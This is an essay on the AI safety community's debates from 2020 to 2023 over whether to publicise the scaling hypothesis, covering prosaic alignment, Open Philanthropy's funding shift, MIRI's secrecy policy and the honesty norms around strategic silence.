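*Just Pivot to AI*, a 2023 post written after ChatGPT's release, judged speaking up much more harshly. The post, whose full title adds "The secret is out", argues that scaling had remained a "Thielian secret" until recently, even though the proof was public. The term refers to the investor Peter Thiel's advice that start-ups look for important truths few people accept. According to the post, while the secret lasted, any work that might lead more people to believe in scaling was "extremely risky, and imo very unethical".

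The objection to Gwern's comment treated OpenAI as an altruistic leader, but the post treats it as a reckless one and argues for silence to give it time in which it might stop. This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on who is ahead. Anyone newly convinced of the scaling hypothesis is a possible competitor, and the post predicts that governments will be among them before long. It adds that an AI might faithfully serve the people who control it and still be bad for humanity as a whole, so even a competitor that solved the technical problem of alignment could do great harm.

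The post anticipates the reply that OpenAI was going to convince everyone anyway. It grants that it might have looked that way, but says there was hope until recently that OpenAI would change course. The argument depends heavily on that hope, since by the end of 2020 OpenAI had published the scaling laws, described GPT-3 and sold access to it.

Its evidence that the hypothesis stayed secret is mixed. It says Meta's researchers accepted scaling as a plausible path beyond human intelligence only after ChatGPT, which fits Gwern's impression that the laboratory bought hardware without conviction. It also says DeepMind had believed that many fundamental advances were still necessary. But DeepMind had been building a model larger than GPT-3 since 2020, so it already knew scale was useful, and only the strong form of the hypothesis could have remained secret there.

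The rule is also very broad, covering essays and any project impressive enough to make a doubter reconsider. The post's writer had followed it by telling people to do no work on AI at all. Read strictly, the rule would have barred many demonstrations of what could go wrong with large models, since a frightening demonstration is also impressive. By the same rule, the researchers who measured the scaling laws did far more wrong than anyone who wrote about them afterwards. The post quotes Anthropic's proud account of that research at length but does not draw this conclusion.

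Once the secret was out, the post argued, there was no longer any reason to hold back from most projects. It still advised against working on capabilities at OpenAI or Anthropic, where one big advance could use up much of the remaining time. But it argued that if alignment was very hard, humanity had probably already lost, so people might as well work on "cool AI projects" and try to steer events in the hope that alignment was easy.

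The replies mostly accepted, or at least didn't dispute, that silence had once been right, and argued about what should follow. One reader on LessWrong warned of a new "scaling overhang", in which training grows more powerful while the fairly human-like characters that language models can play have no chance to act or study on their own. The reader suggested that giving those characters more freedom might let them help prevent something inhuman from emerging inside a later model. Another reader didn't understand what counted as a cool AI project, or why improving AI there would be safer than at OpenAI.

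The sharpest reply came from a reader who was working on the hard version of alignment. The reader multiplied the chance that alignment is hard by the value of the work in that case, did the same for the easy case, and found that the hard problem still deserved the effort. The post's writer answered that everyone would die anyway if alignment was hard, so it was better to bet on it being easy. The reader objected that the difficulty of alignment is a fact, the same for everybody, and that choosing to work on the easy case doesn't make alignment easy.

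## Speaking up to redirect alignment research and funding

The case for keeping quiet assumes that no benefit of speaking outweighs the harm. People who rejected that assumption mostly thought that if advanced AI was going to come from scaled-up language models, AI safety researchers and their funders needed to know, since many of those researchers were working on something else in 2020.

### Prosaic AI alignment

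Paul Christiano made an early version of this argument in November 2016, before the first GPT model. He asked what would happen if researchers built AGI with known training methods and a great deal of computing power, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called the result prosaic AGI. Prosaic AI alignment is the work of making such a system pursue what people want.

Christiano gave prosaic AGI only a "reasonable" chance, meaning above 10%, but thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. Nobody knew how to align such a system, and they wouldn't learn how by building one, since by definition it would involve no new ideas. Researchers could start immediately because they already had the learning methods to study. He also expected prosaic AGI to be more likely if AGI came soon, and guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps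 ten times more if AI arrived within 15 years than if it took longer. Even people who thought the problem insoluble had a reason to work on it, because strong evidence of this might persuade AI developers to slow down or try another approach.

At least one leading safety researcher, Paul Christiano, acted on this view well before GPT-3 and without the influence of Gwern's essay. Filan (2021), introducing an interview with him, says that Christiano joined OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team.

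### Jones's complaint

Andy Jones thought many others did need to be told. In the thread under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, he wrote that a lot of AI safety people seemed to have "missed the mark", because much of their work seemed likely to help make a hypothetical kind of AI safe rather than the prosaic kind that companies were building. He was reluctant to criticise them too loudly, since "AI anxiety" had first appeared in his own diary only on 3 June 2020. He also understood that the field had developed this way because many safety researchers worried about the worst case, in which something harmless-looking improves itself until it is dangerous. He admitted that it was easy to fault them after events had taken a milder course.

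A commenter gave four reasons why a researcher might still choose other work:

- Making prosaic AI safe may be so hopeless that it is better to plan for a world where AGI takes a long time, even if that world is unlikely.
- Switching fields makes a researcher less productive for an extended period.
- People disagree about how likely prosaic AGI is.
- There may be too few clear projects to join.

A researcher who thinks aligning prosaic AI is hopeless can accept everything Gwern says about scaling and continue the same work with an earlier deadline. Christiano had already answered this position in part. He thought nobody had come close to a rigorous argument that it was hopeless, and that it was unwise to be confident that no method could exist.

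The commenter suggested that switching might reduce a researcher's productivity to about 60% of its old level. Suppose that work aimed at the wrong kind of AI is worthless and that an hour of well-aimed work is equally valuable whichever kind arrives. With a permanent loss of productivity, switching to work on prosaic AGI would be worthwhile if its probability were above 63%. If the loss lasted two years of a ten-year career, the threshold would be 52%. But if Christiano was right that work matters ten times more when AI comes soon, and if prosaic AGI is the kind that comes soon, the threshold would be about 14% even with a permanent loss. Few people who had read the GPT-3 paper and worried about AI would have put the probability much lower than that. The commenter's objection is therefore serious only for someone who doubts that work matters so much more when AI comes soon.

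Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* addressed the disagreement over probabilities, where an essay on scaling could help most. It could do very little about the shortage of projects, because a researcher it fully convinced would still not have known what to work on.

People in the thread then discussed the joke about the drunkard who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. One person could never decide whether the moral was to search under the light or to hunt in the dark. Another thought the moral was to spend a lot of time building better streetlights.

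### A safety group in 2010

Another commenter tested Jones's complaint by imagining a tiny organisation in about 2010 that worked only on aligning scaled-up versions of that year's best AI systems, and asking whether it would have achieved more than MIRI.

Much of the group's work would have succeeded at first and then become obsolete, because deep learning was about to replace the systems it studied. Early concrete results might still have brought it talent, money and respect, which it could have used to work on deep learning once that began to outperform other methods. But it might also have become a laughing stock by 2015 and discredited the field, or been too committed to its approach to change while crowding out other groups. It might have stated its problems less clearly than MIRI did and attracted people who answered the wrong questions.

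The commenter's worst case was a hostile takeover like the one in nanotechnology. When a lot of federal money arrived early in that field, established academics and industry representatives pushed out its founder, Eric Drexler, and spent the money on ordinary materials science that they called nanotechnology.

A reply suggested that the group could have had a more modest success by building datasets and public rankings, which tend to stay useful for years, as ImageNet did for image recognition. Nearly every plan for alignment involves predicting what people prefer, but the person replying could find only two datasets on the subject.

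The thought experiment is a good objection to the rule that safety researchers should always study the best systems of the day. It's a weaker objection to studying language models in 2020, because Gwern claimed that this particular architecture would keep improving with size. Someone in 2010 had no comparable reason to expect that year's methods to last. Transformers have lasted so far, but researchers in 2020 had to decide whether to study them without knowing that they would.

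### What the public texts asked for

In July 2020 a LessWrong user called orthonormal posted "Developmental Stages of GPTs". According to *10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI?*, a follow-up question on the forum, orthonormal explained why people might need "zero more cognitive breakthroughs" to reach transformative AI, meaning AI with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be enough. If that was right, safety researchers had no reason to wait for a later discovery to learn what they were dealing with. One participant in the follow-up discussion went further, giving a 90% chance of transformative AI before 2025 if orthonormal was right and somebody built a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 within months.

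Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, was much more cautious about dates. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Cotra considered several comparisons with biology and gave the most weight to a neural network that does about as much computation as a human brain. Such a model would have around 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. The median estimate for training it lay between 10^31 and 10^38 operations, or 32 million to 320 trillion times GPT-3's training compute. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how long the model must act during training before anyone can judge how well it did. Cotra thought that models trained on short stretches of activity could probably automate or speed up more than 5% of paid human work.

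This gave a numerical estimate of how much scaling was needed, a step nostalgebraist thought the enthusiasts had skipped. Readers who disagreed could also change one input and see how the date changed.

Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong on 18 September 2020, asking readers to give feedback and to limit sharing, in particular by not posting key graphs on Facebook or Twitter. Cotra's stated reasons were that the report might contain errors and didn't represent Open Philanthropy's official view, not that the argument should be kept secret from Google. The request would still have reduced the hazard Bostrom associated with vivid presentation, because anyone could read the argument but had to work through four long documents to do so.

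*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, March 2021) proposed specific work for safety researchers, which neither of the previous two texts did. Cotra's example was medical advice. GPT-3 had absorbed a vast amount about symptoms and remedies, and could perhaps have given better advice than strangers on Reddit. But because it was trained to predict text, it tended to answer like a random internet user. Cotra saw getting the model to give its best advice as a small version of the problem of supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors.

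Cotra proposed a way to practise, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than some people and worse than others, and try to help the less capable people train it as well as the experts could. For instance, people who can't program might train a model to write short functions, using tools that explain the code or divide the checking among many helpers. Researchers then compare the results with the experts' work to see whether the method succeeded. One commenter stressed that nothing from the experts should enter the training, or the test would prove little, and Cotra agreed.

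Cotra asked readers who thought the idea harmful or inferior to other research to say so, and those with better projects to describe them. Cotra suggested that senior researchers and professors who could already adjust a large model consider trying a project. Software engineers and students were asked to keep the idea in mind for a few years, since few jobs of this kind existed. Cotra also explained how Jones's complaint had come to be justified. Until about 2019, researchers had no access to models that could beat people at loosely defined tasks of this kind, and by then they had largely settled their agendas.

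In March Open Philanthropy was not accepting applications for such work and was unsure how much priority to give it. By October it was offering money. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, dated 28 October 2021, invited proposals for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems. In it, Beckstead and Bergal offered up to $1 million over two years to anyone in a university, in a company or working alone. They named four directions:

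- measuring and forecasting risks, including abilities that emerge unexpectedly
- improving the feedback people give to models
- interpretability
- making models truthful and honest

Beckstead and Bergal wrote that they were focusing on scenarios where developers build advanced AI out of large neural networks. They suggested GPT-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-J to applicants as freely available models, and offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger ones. EleutherAI had hoped to make this kind of outside research possible.

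### MIRI changes course

MIRI was the obvious target of Jones's complaint, although its record was more mixed than the complaint suggests. Taylor (2016) set out eight research areas for aligning advanced machine learning systems, and insisted that solutions should still work when the systems became far more capable. But in 2017 MIRI put its main effort into a different programme, most of which it did not disclose.

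MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) reported that this programme had "largely failed". Its executive director, Nate Soares, said he had hoped to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters by which neural networks learn. He no longer had enough hope in the programme to make it his main effort, and neither did Yudkowsky. Some of the staff were leaving, and others were trying to rescue parts of the work or look for something new.

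The December statement doesn't support reading this as a response to GPT-3. It never mentions GPT-3, and it says that MIRI's next directions are unlikely to resemble those popular elsewhere. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, however, says that MIRI had been fairly public about shifting towards the alignment of transformers because of OpenAI's work. Soares did say that the work was going too slowly given how far off AGI might be. He may have come to expect AGI sooner after GPT-3, but he doesn't say so, and he was also unsure whether the programme had failed because of its theory, its execution or the difficulty of the subject.

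MIRI's researchers are therefore a good example of people who thought prosaic approaches unpromising and wouldn't have adopted them just because scaling worked. Their views varied, though. MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger spent much of 2020 on an overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, which he described as the leading prosaic ones. Cotra reported that Yudkowsky felt "cautious relative optimism" about the kind of research in the March 2021 post, compared with other work outside MIRI.

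### Did anyone move?

Jones had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety. When he retracted his forecast, he said he knew nobody else who had done the same. That surprised him, because people in his circles ought to have been primed to react as he did.

By November 2021 he was an engineer at Anthropic and described a busier field. *AI safety needs great engineers*, which Jones (2021), in *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic* helped to publicise, says that many safety people "sat up and noticed" GPT-3. It says AI safety had "suddenly developed an empirical subfield" because problems expected in dangerous future systems might already be present in weaker ones, so researchers could now run experiments instead of only making predictions.

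These two accounts are compatible. Someone already working on safety could turn to language models without dropping anything, and Jones's earlier remark covered only people he knew. The November post was also a recruiting advertisement, so its writer had a reason to make the field sound lively. But its main message was that Anthropic and several other safety organisations couldn't find enough engineers, which suggests that interest had grown much faster than the number of people able to act on it.

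There were other signs that alignment research was shifting. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later did safety work at Anthropic, wrote in July 2021 that prosaic alignment "might be the only kind we get", and that the deadline might be very early. Under Cotra's March 2021 post, someone from Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant on GPT-3, said the group was already working on just this kind of problem. One commenter asked why Open Philanthropy was hesitating over work that already seemed standard. Cotra answered that other kinds of alignment research had received far more money and researchers' time.

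The clearest evidence is the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended in April 2022 from its call for proposals. Open Philanthropy's version of *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives the total as $14.5 million, while Good Ventures' version gives $16.6 million. Either figure is more than three times the $4.38 million that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in 2020. Recipients included researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Toronto and New York University, most of whom the forum debate would probably never have reached. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* describes a later call, with about $40 million in grants planned across 21 areas in 2025, but by then ChatGPT's release had already convinced many people that language models were worth studying.

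By the end of the period, at least one sceptic thought the redirection had gone too far. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* argues that transformers might soon give way to something quite different, and that nobody could predict how much of the safety work on them would carry over. It also suggests that too many safety resources were going to transformers, given how many organisations and academics already worked on them. Transformers have not been replaced, but such a complaint from somebody familiar with the field is evidence that its focus had shifted in the eighteen months or so since Jones accused it of neglecting the AI that companies were building.

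Most of this movement followed GPT-3 itself, and it's hard to say how much the writing about GPT-3 added. Jones, who changed his life most visibly, had at least come across Gwern's public commentary. The diary entry in which he first recorded his anxiety, six days after the GPT-3 paper, included a link to Gwern's May newsletter, though the link doesn't show whether GPT-3 or the newsletter persuaded him.

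### Would private persuasion have done as well?

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of alignment research, might not have needed public statements to learn about scaling. It could ask its technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, and apparently had. Cotra's timelines report grew out of discussions with them.

The leading researchers were nearly as easy to reach. Cotra got comments from Christiano, Yudkowsky, Hubinger, Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan and others on drafts of the March 2021 post. Someone at OpenAI replied to the published version that the company was already doing similar work, "largely thanks to Paul's influence". Christiano had exerted that influence as a colleague at OpenAI, years before anyone wrote a forum post about overhangs.

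Private persuasion works less well on people nobody has thought to approach. Jones was not in AI safety in the spring of 2020, so no list of safety researchers would have included him. A grant-maker that wants proposals from strangers in universities has to advertise, and Cotra included informing others and allowing follow-up work outside Open Philanthropy among her reasons for making the timelines report public. The report became a common starting point for argument. One reader, commenting on *Draft report on AI timelines*, called it the best thing ever written on the subject and thought all discussion of timelines should begin there. More than a hundred later posts and comments link to it. Those citations don't show that anyone changed careers, but a memo passed between friends would have led to neither citations nor career changes.

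Going public also didn't require making Gwern's argument. Beckstead and Bergal only had to claim that certain research would help if advanced AI comes from large neural networks. A professor could apply for a grant with no opinion about whether scale was enough or how soon AGI would arrive, and an executive would find nothing in the call for proposals to justify a larger training run. This was an alternative to both silence and the full case for scaling, but a conditional claim rarely makes anyone leave a job. Jones and Hatfield-Dodds were both moved by the thought that AGI was coming, and soon.

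### Did the redirected researchers advance capabilities?

Cotra considered this objection. Even researchers who never enlarged a model might attract more investment in scaling by showing how useful existing models could be. Cotra tried to limit this risk by excluding any project that made a model larger. But Cotra's rules also favoured results that felt impressive and valuable, and Cotra conceded that exciting demonstrations are much more likely to attract money than written arguments. By that reasoning, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, as a written argument, was less likely to attract investment in scaling than the safety research it was supposed to encourage.

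Cotra's main defence was that the world was spending roughly 100 times more on AI as a whole than on alignment work of this kind. Each dollar spent on the new research would therefore have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as it expanded the alignment effort. Attracting that much would be unusual even for someone trying to do it. Cotra was also not fully convinced that speeding up AI would be bad overall.

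The calculation counts only money. A commenter passed on a different worry, that alignment research may lie closer to AGI than ordinary commercial research does, and so speed up its arrival more per dollar. The obvious example is human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then makes the preferred kind more likely. Cotra's template for the new research was a 2020 OpenAI project, led by Christiano, that used this method to improve summaries. Cotra guessed that without him, nobody would have published human feedback research of similar scale and quality for another year or so. Cotra meant this as evidence that alignment researchers could make a difference. But OpenAI later used the same method to turn its text predictors into ChatGPT, which, according to the 2023 post declaring the secret out, ended the long neglect of scaling. If Cotra's guess is right, a researcher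 motivated by safety may have helped end that neglect sooner.

It isn't fair to blame the people who spoke up in 2020 for that side effect, because Christiano had chosen his direction years earlier, but it does show what kind of side effect to expect from encouraging more people to follow him. Anthropic's hiring in 2021 is a more direct case. The company advertised for engineers who could write a substantial addition to a major machine learning library, and who preferably knew how to run programs across many computers. An engineer with those skills can build experiments on a large model, and can equally well help to train a larger one. Jones had called for safety researchers to work on the AI that companies were actually building, and he did so himself by joining a company that builds it.

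## Truth-telling norms and strategic silence

Most of the people who argued over whether to publicise scaling judged actions by their consequences. They also thought people should follow the evidence wherever it leads and argue about it openly, which was more or less why LessWrong existed. These two principles are usually compatible, but they conflict when a true statement might do harm. Forum members had fought over such statements in July 2019, a year before Gwern's essay.

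Silence also posed a practical problem. Safety researchers learned much of what they expected of AGI from one another, so without open discussion they might go on preparing for the wrong kind.

### Four ways of keeping quiet

Suppose a researcher gives the strong scaling hypothesis a 70% chance and fears that saying so will encourage a race. The researcher could do any of the following:

| Choice | Example | Is it dishonest? |
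|---|---|---|
| Decline to speak | Publish nothing about scaling | No |
| Speak only in private | Send a memo to colleagues and a grant-maker | No, unless the public version contradicts it |
| Play the belief down | Call scaling "one possibility among many" | Yes, if honesty means not misleading people; no, if it only means not saying false things |
| Assert what one does not believe | Say that GPT-3 proves scaling a dead end | Yes |

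Declining to speak deceives hardly anyone, because readers know that people don't publish most of what they think. Playing down a belief is harder to judge. A researcher who thinks the scaling hypothesis is 70% likely to be true may write only true sentences, but choose them so that readers come away with a lower estimate. Most people who care about honesty would object if they found out, but the practice is tempting because they seldom would.

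The person who objected to spreading Gwern's comment about Google and DeepMind only wanted it to get less attention, and no honesty norm forbids that. But someone who has decided to say nothing will eventually be asked a direct question, and will then find it much easier to answer vaguely than to refuse to answer.

### The dispute over appeals to consequences

In logic, an appeal to consequences is the mistake of concluding that a claim is false because it would be bad if it were true. The LessWrong dispute was about a broader sense of the term, which includes deciding whether to say something based on the effects of saying it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, argued against this practice in *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences* (2019), a conversation between two fictional characters.

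Carter and Quinn are discussing a charity that saves puppies from drowning. It reports saving 2,170 puppies in a year on $1.2 million, or $553 each. Carter has talked to former employees and thinks the real number is 138, or about $8,700 each. Quinn answers that it is bad to say this even if it's true, because donations will fall and more puppies will drown.

Carter accepts that consequences matter when deciding what to do, but nobody can check Quinn's argument while obeying Quinn's rule. The argument assumes that the charity is good. Testing this requires discussing how many puppies it saves, and Quinn objects to that discussion because it would hurt a good charity, so Quinn is using the belief to exclude evidence against it. Quinn also counts only the lost donations, leaving out what people would learn about charities in general and the chance that their money would go to a better one.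 And if everyone suppressed facts for a good cause, Quinn would have little reason to trust the beliefs behind the calculation.

The dialogue's conclusion is milder than its tone. It allows people to weigh the consequences privately and decide to say nothing. It also allows a group to agree in advance that some subjects, such as other people's sex lives, are off limits. The characters rule out only what Quinn did, which was to answer a factual claim by saying that making it was harmful. One participant in the surrounding debate suggested that people could first settle whether a claim should be made and then return to the claim itself. The reply was that this would make it far too easy to silence people.

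Jeff Kaufman, who posts as jefftk, gave the best argument on the other side in *Appeals to Consequences* (2019). He thought the puppy charity was a poor test because Carter's statement plainly does more good than harm, so readers all share the same intuition about it. He proposed a different case, in which Carter runs a small study of a new infant vaccine and finds more autism in the group that received it. The result may be a fluke, but if newspapers report that scientists finally admit vaccines cause autism, parents will refuse unrelated vaccines and people will die of measles. Kaufman argued that Carter should tell the regulator, other researchers and anyone who might fund a larger study, but avoid the press.

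A commenter on Taylor's dialogue accepted most of this but changed the order of the steps. The commenter argued that Carter should first treat the result as some evidence that the accepted view of vaccines is wrong, and consider that other researchers may have found the same thing and hidden it. Carter should then estimate how much harm the news would do. If the study still looked like a fluke, Carter could reasonably share it with researchers but not with reporters.

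The scaling case resembles the vaccine example more than the charity example. People who feared that Gwern's essay would start a race already accepted that scaling worked, so they weren't protecting a belief about scaling from criticism. But they also assumed that Google was unconvinced and that an essay might change its mind. Both assumptions were doubtful, and Andy Jones could challenge them only because Gwern's comment and the objection to it were public. Taylor's argument holds up well here, because if the objector had privately persuaded Gwern to delete the comment, nobody else could have pointed out the weak assumptions.

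Kaufman's advice depended on the audience. He thought friends and colleagues should talk freely, because they share enough context to avoid misunderstandings and because people need somewhere to think aloud. Writers with a large audience should take more care. For cases in between, he thought most people could put almost anything in a public post if they made it "sufficiently verbose, boring, or informal", unless they were very well known or the subject was explosive. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* would fit that description more easily than *The Scaling Hypothesis*, though the paper gave rivals far more of the evidence.

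### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Earlier that month Taylor had published a post about AI, "The AI Timelines Scam". Taylor argued that people were promoting short timelines (forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon) because they gained money and influence from them, while those who doubted the forecasts kept quiet. The post opens with an organisation that expects AGI within about 20 years but keeps many of its reasons secret, saying that revealing them would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

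Some readers objected to the word "scam", which suggests deliberate fraud. Taylor's argument depends only on motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely come to believe what benefits them. Incentives can also push forecasters to say AGI is further away, which is a more serious problem for the argument. An established researcher who announced in 2019 that AGI was near risked looking like a crank, and Gwern soon accused AI experts of caring mainly about staying respectable. Someone who knows only that a forecaster has a motive can't tell which way to correct the forecast.

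Taylor's doubts about short timelines look weaker now, since capabilities have improved much faster than most people expected in 2019. But her remedy, open argument, doesn't depend on who was right. Having to state the reasons for short timelines would have exposed weak reasoning if the timelines were hype, and would have given doubters the evidence to change their minds if the timelines were correct. Secrecy prevents both corrections, so it should worry people who expect AGI soon as much as it worried Taylor.

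### Secrecy at MIRI

In November 2018, MIRI made it official policy to keep most results inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because release would help with safety in some specific way. Its executive director, Nate Soares, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default" in *2018 Update Our New Research Directions*.

Soares explained the worry with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so a programmer knows how large the error in a result can be. It makes calculations safer but not faster, and if MIRI's discoveries were like that, MIRI should publish them as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though it can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself. MIRI's alignment ideas might turn out to be like that too, and nobody could tell in advance which kind a new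 idea was.

The policy was also meant to help people think. According to Soares, researchers shied away from ideas they might have to publish until they had worked out whether those ideas could make AI more powerful, which most never had time to do. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everybody knew that nothing would be shared outside. He added that outsiders weren't missing much, because the current work was like Faraday's journals, which most physicists could skip until Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

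Soares wrote that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's theoretical insights were less likely to influence how others made AI more capable, so releasing them was less dangerous. Oddly, this implies that a stronger case for scaling made MIRI's theoretical work safer to publish but Gwern's essay more dangerous.

The announcement got a fairly warm reception. In the LessWrong thread that Bensinger opened with *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Ben Pace called the decision quite sensible, mainly because it would help researchers focus. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted OpenAI's Jack Clark, who thought the step useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences.

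Some of that data came from *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, which Taylor published in October 2021. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops on reasoning and shared many people with MIRI. Her account concerns 2017, before the policy was public. By then MIRI's leaders had come to expect AGI sooner, and many researchers were working on secret projects. Taylor and others were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might have to admit that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to go to an executive, who would connect people whose projects overlapped.

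Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. People discouraged her, arguing that a real conversation about timelines would bring AI sooner. They told her she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. The limits on speech were themselves awkward to mention, so she found it hard to discuss whether they made sense. Quinn's move had become an informal rule, with the same flaw Carter had identified.

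Others who had been there gave a mixed response. Soares believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her memories but thought she had misconstrued several conversations, including some of his own. He was reluctant to comment because criticism from a former employer might discourage others from airing complaints. Someone who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI described a very different experience but said this didn't make Taylor's account false. Another participant had the impression that many researchers liked the secrecy because saying nothing was simpler than keeping track of what they were allowed to say. Taylor replied that the policy had been mandatory.

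Few people defended the specific rules. One commenter thought it sensible to keep clever ideas for building AGI off the internet but "nuts" to keep them from colleagues who understood the danger. Another asked whether anybody believed that a discussion of timelines among rationalists would noticeably speed up AI, and doubted it.

Most of the argument was about the cause of a severe mental health crisis Taylor had suffered in 2017. She linked it to the atmosphere around MIRI, while the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander blamed the influence of a different circle. In a follow-up that December, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor noted that her post had fallen from more than 200 points to 61 after his comment, which had 382. The dispute matters for judging her wider claims about the community, but it has little bearing on what the secrecy rules were.

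Her account shows a gap between the policy's purpose and earlier practice. Soares wanted researchers to think freely and share ideas internally before worrying about whether outsiders should see them, but the rule against asking questions restricted what researchers could learn from one another. Because of the secrecy, outsiders could hardly tell for two years after the announcement whether MIRI was guarding a dangerous discovery or had found little of importance. In December 2020, MIRI reported that the programme had largely failed.

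In 2018 MIRI said emphatically that it was doing research, not outreach. It has since reversed that choice. One reader of its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the new focus on policy and public outreach, and wondered whether staff hired for technical work could switch to it.

### Talk that informs and coordinates

In the August 2020 discussion of OpenAI on LessWrong, a user called Vaniver said that the company's effect on AI risk was hard to discuss in public. Talk about an organisation both informs people and coordinates them. "OpenAI makes things worse" is an estimate that may be right or wrong, but it also signals to engineers that they shouldn't work there and to donors that they shouldn't fund it. Speakers know this, so they don't say exactly what they think.

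A safety researcher who thinks OpenAI does slightly more harm than good might have friends there, hope to influence them, and so write that the question is complicated. A second researcher with the same view might want to stop graduates from joining, and so write that OpenAI is reckless. A reader who sees both posts will conclude that the experts disagree. The reader can't work out what the researchers think by averaging the posts, because the reader doesn't know how far each post is from what its writer believes.

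A commenter on Taylor's dialogue had offered a similar explanation a year earlier. The commenter argued that in public, people treat arguments as soldiers in a fight over policy, and it may be reasonable to withhold a true statement that would help the wrong side. People therefore need private places to work out which policies to support. Carter seemed to think the conversation was private, and Quinn that it was public. The reply was that private thinking depends on public information, since someone who reasons alone from an encyclopedia will be misled if the encyclopedia is wrong.

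Vaniver's point makes Taylor's norm harder to apply. Carter treats the effects of a statement as a distraction from whether it's true, which works well enough when the claim is about a number of puppies. But when people are deciding whether to support OpenAI, the effects on hiring and funding are the reason they are talking, and a speaker who ignores those effects may give an advantage to someone who doesn't. The same problem applied to scaling, since anyone who said that OpenAI was ahead because it had been right about scale also gave ambitious engineers a reason to apply there.

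### When a statement carries no information

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* is harsher on AI experts, arguing that they had no coherent model of how AI progresses, learned nothing from their failed predictions, and mainly wanted to calm the public and remain respectable. It concludes that their comments on AI risk were "meaningless", because the experts would have said the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true.

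This can be put as a calculation. Let *H* be the scaling hypothesis and *S* the statement an expert makes. Bayes' rule says how much a listener should change their mind:

$$\frac{P(H \mid S)}{P(\text{not } H \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

The fraction on the far right is the odds the listener gave *H* beforehand. The fraction next to it is the probability that the expert would make the statement if *H* is true, divided by the probability that they would make it if *H* is false. Gwern charges that this fraction equals one. If so, the listener's odds should not change, however eminent the expert.

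The charge that researchers mostly said whatever kept them respectable is too sweeping, and it undermines another of Gwern's arguments. Gwern had used researchers' scorn for OpenAI's results as evidence that they didn't believe in scaling. If the charge is true, their scorn was weak evidence of what they believed. Some sceptics also made claims that could turn out wrong. For example, nostalgebraist forecast that little would come of language models' abstract reasoning. This was evidence of what nostalgebraist believed, because a person who expected the opposite would not have written it.

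Gwern's reasoning also applies to silence. Suppose a reader thinks a researcher has a 50% chance of believing in scaling, and that believers say so publicly 80% of the time while non-believers never do. If the researcher says nothing, the reader should lower the estimate to 17%. But if believers have adopted a policy of discretion and speak up only 10% of the time, the same silence should lower the estimate only to 47%, so the reader learns almost nothing from it.

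The policy protects secrets by making silence uninformative. MIRI's researchers were told not to ask each other about their work for the same reason. If only people with secret projects refuse to answer, a refusal reveals that someone has one, so everyone has to refuse. But once outsiders know about the policy, they can no longer take some comfort when well-informed people don't raise an alarm.

Playing beliefs down does even more damage. If readers suspect that safety researchers understate how promising they think scaling is, they will also discount researchers who honestly doubt it. An honest sceptic in that community would struggle to be believed, since someone hiding their belief in scaling would also say "I don't think this will work".

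### Two hard cases

A researcher who thinks there is an even chance of AGI within ten years might be asked directly when it will arrive. "I don't discuss timelines" is an honest answer, but it conceals the researcher's belief only if they would also say it when expecting AGI in a century. If they discuss long timelines freely but refuse to discuss short ones, the refusal reveals the belief. "It's very uncertain" is also true, but the questioner will probably infer a much later date, so this answer plays the belief down.

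The researcher could also give the number and keep the reasons private. A colleague choosing a research project would learn something useful, and a rival would get no argument to show an executive. But a short timeline with secret reasons is what Taylor's colleague called a good lie, and the questioner can judge it only by the researcher's reputation. The choice should depend partly on who is asking. Under Kaufman's advice, a fellow safety researcher should get the number and the reasons, while a journalist might get a polite refusal. Treating them differently is easier to defend if the researcher is willing to tell the journalist that some questions are off limits.

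The second case is an outsider who works out a laboratory's secret from public information. In the autumn of 2020, for example, somebody might have studied DeepMind's publications and hiring and concluded that it was about to train a model larger than GPT-3. The outsider has made no promises and used no leaked documents. They can honestly publish the inference or keep it private, as long as they don't deny it when asked, so the choice depends on the consequences. The harm of publishing is limited because others can draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, but a clear post would save them the work and might prompt a competitor to hurry.

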